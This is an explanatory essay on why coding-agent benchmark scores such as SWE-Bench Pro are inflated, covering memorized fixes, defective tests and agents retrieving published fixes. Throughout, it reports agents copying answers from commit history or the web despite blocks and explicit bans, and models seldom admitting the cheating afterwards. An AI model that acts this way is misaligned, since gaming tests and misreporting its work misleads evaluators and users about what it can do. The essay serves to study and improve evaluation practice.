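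The third repair depended on knowing which settings the test software uses. The task's configuration contained the fix's identifier in a field the software ignored, so deleting it there would have changed nothing. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often repairs fail, but they are reason enough to rerun agents after every repair and read the new passing runs.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

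OpenAI's change of benchmark in 2026 addressed one cause of inflated scores but left another in place. On 23 February, it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because many tests rejected correct work and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's memory probes had found some contamination there too, but the cases were fewer and milder, and no model had reproduced a complete reference patch.

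SWE-Bench Pro was designed to prevent training contamination. According to its description on Harbor, a platform for agent evaluations, the public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Other tasks use private code from startups. A licence may discourage a company from training on a project, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the project's web page during a test.

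OpenAI's probes couldn't have detected that problem, because they tested what models remembered, not what an agent could find with a command line. The leak was already public. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 report, filed in the benchmark's repository, that the task environments exposed later commits. OpenAI's recommendation doesn't mention the leak.

Even the finding about memory soon needed qualifying. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched the model in April. Anthropic reported in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some of the problems in both SWE-Bench Pro and Verified.

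Others caught agents retrieving the fixes. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), links to runs in which agents found them in the repository's history or over the network. CAIS moved the history to a hidden folder and blocked five GitHub addresses, but warned that stronger models might find a way around this. They may well do so, because the history was still in the container and other sites carry copies of the code. Poolside and Cursor also reported retrieval on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the commit history.

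OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July for a different reason. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are defective. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 of them, and software engineers confirmed 249 in a separate review. The defects were tests that were too strict or covered too little, missing requirements, and misleading descriptions. The audit didn't look for copied fixes or test whether models had memorized the tasks.

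OpenAI's own numbers suggest that it should have looked at how models passed the defective tasks. The best score it gives for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If 249 tasks were defective, 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on defective tasks. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the defect engineers chose most often was low test coverage, which could let incomplete work pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other main defects, most of which tend to make correct work fail. Good guesses, reviewers who judged tasks too harshly, recall or retrieval could explain these passes, as with the defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the audit can't show which.

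A developer who followed OpenAI's February advice would have moved to a benchmark with less evidence of memorization, but agents could still copy fixes there. Repairing only the defects that OpenAI described in July would not have stopped the copying. Artificial Analysis addressed it by switching to DeepSWE, whose tasks have no upstream fix to retrieve. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in the ranking, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. But Rajan's estimate of how many DeepSWE passes are wrong differs widely from that of Yao and colleagues, so the new ranking may still reflect a good deal of lenient grading.

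### What each cause means for users and for safety

Memorized fixes shouldn't help a model with new problems. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a model score 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganizes a team around it. If part of that score came from memorized fixes, the model will do worse on the company's own bugs, which it has never seen.

A company with a known bug in an open-source library would usually want the agent to retrieve the published fix, which the maintainers have already reviewed. For a bug in the company's private code, there is no published fix to retrieve, so the sealed score is the better guide. If lenient grading raised the score, the agent may deliver incomplete work that looks finished, and someone will have to check it.

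Unlike recalling a memorized fix, exploiting a test against instructions breaks a rule during the test, so it is evidence about how the agent behaves. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a model that pursues goals by unauthorized means could cause harm in deployment, particularly in high-stakes uses. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their actions wrong less than half the time.

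How serious the conduct is depends on what the agent had been told and whether it was open about what it did. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the planted solution in a run without a warning, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. That pass is weak evidence of the model's skill, but it isn't good evidence of dishonesty. A note in the folder only explained what the files were for, although Roth and colleagues describe it as indicating that agents shouldn't explore the folder. Gemini's 16.3% after an explicit ban is much stronger evidence of misconduct.

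How often a model cheats also depends on what the test lets it access. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, Luo and colleagues found violations on 73% for Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the newer Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were 11% and zero. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because access to the history and the web differed between sets of runs. The lower rates could instead reflect fewer opportunities to cheat.

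If an auditor mistakes retrieval for training contamination, the benchmark's owner pays for new tasks that leave the score inflated, and the developer searches its training data for a leak that isn't there. The report also loses evidence about the agent's conduct, because the auditor blames the training data even when the agent broke a rule.

The opposite mistake, where the auditor blames retrieval for an answer the model recalled, can be just as harmful. The sealed score will seem to have passed a strict check, and people may accuse the model of cheating when it only remembered the answer.

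Overcorrecting is dangerous in tests of hazardous skills. Agents often look up answers they don't need, so an evaluator who counts every looked-up solution to a hacking puzzle as a failure could underestimate a model's ability to carry out attacks. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its decisions about deployment and safety, so an error in either direction could affect whether it releases a model and with what safeguards.

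### Whether sealed tests are realistic

Jain argues that an agent's access to the web and old commits should depend on what the test is meant to measure. Programmers routinely use both, so a test that forbids them may seem to measure an artificial skill. If the test is about how well an agent uses everything around a real code base, broad access may be part of the task. But if it is about fixing a bug that a public project has since fixed, open access can turn the test into a search for the answer.

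This reply seems right, and for repository history, removing only the later commits even makes the test more realistic, because a programmer who worked on the bug when it was new could read earlier commits but not the future fix. The software vendor Superconductor keeps the history up to the starting commit, deletes everything that could lead to later ones, and leaves Git working normally. Cursor's seal replaced the whole history with a single commit, so its agents also lost earlier discussions and changes that might have legitimately helped them.

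Web access is harder to control because it is difficult to give an agent the internet as it was on a particular day. Blocking it completely removes the published fix, but also the manuals and error reports that an engineer would properly read. An evaluator could save the permitted documentation in the container, or report scores with and without web access. Jain prefers private code, which lets the agent use its normal tools without finding the answer, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

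### What a report should disclose

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with the results of manual review, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, the steps taken against leakage, the remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how it was checked.

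His proposal needs additions before another auditor could check which cause inflated a score. Shao and colleagues recommend disclosing which resources the agent could see and which the test withheld, keeping the run records, and reporting how much of the benchmark the audit covered. Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to agree on standard rules about tools for each benchmark so that scores from different groups are comparable. The following list draws on these recommendations and the checks in the earlier sections.

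| What to disclose | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions, tools, network rules and state of the repository's history | Whether the agent could reach the answer, and whether doing so broke a rule |
| Model version, effort setting, agent software and number of attempts | Whether two runs are comparable |
| Submitted patches and full run records | Whether the agent retrieved the answer, and whether its work was correct |
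| Grades for each task under each condition | Which passes disappeared in the sealed run or under stricter grading |
| Training cutoff, task dates, and memory probes with their control results | Whether recall was possible and how strong the evidence for it is |
| Labels for defective tasks, with reasons | Whether the reviewers were right, and what the score is without those tasks |
| How the auditor chose runs, how often the detector erred, and how flagged runs were counted | Whether a rate applies to the whole benchmark |

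Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for each task. Without those labels, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the tasks OpenAI considered sound, or check whether passes on the defective tasks involved copying. Dan and colleagues recommend that maintainers release all grades and number each version of a benchmark, because a score may otherwise refer to tasks that have since changed.

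Full disclosure carries a risk because run records and patches contain answers. Once they are on the open web, they can enter the next model's training data or turn up in an agent's search results. Evaluators can publish task numbers, grades and defect labels openly, and share patches and run records in password-protected files with anyone who wants to repeat the audit.
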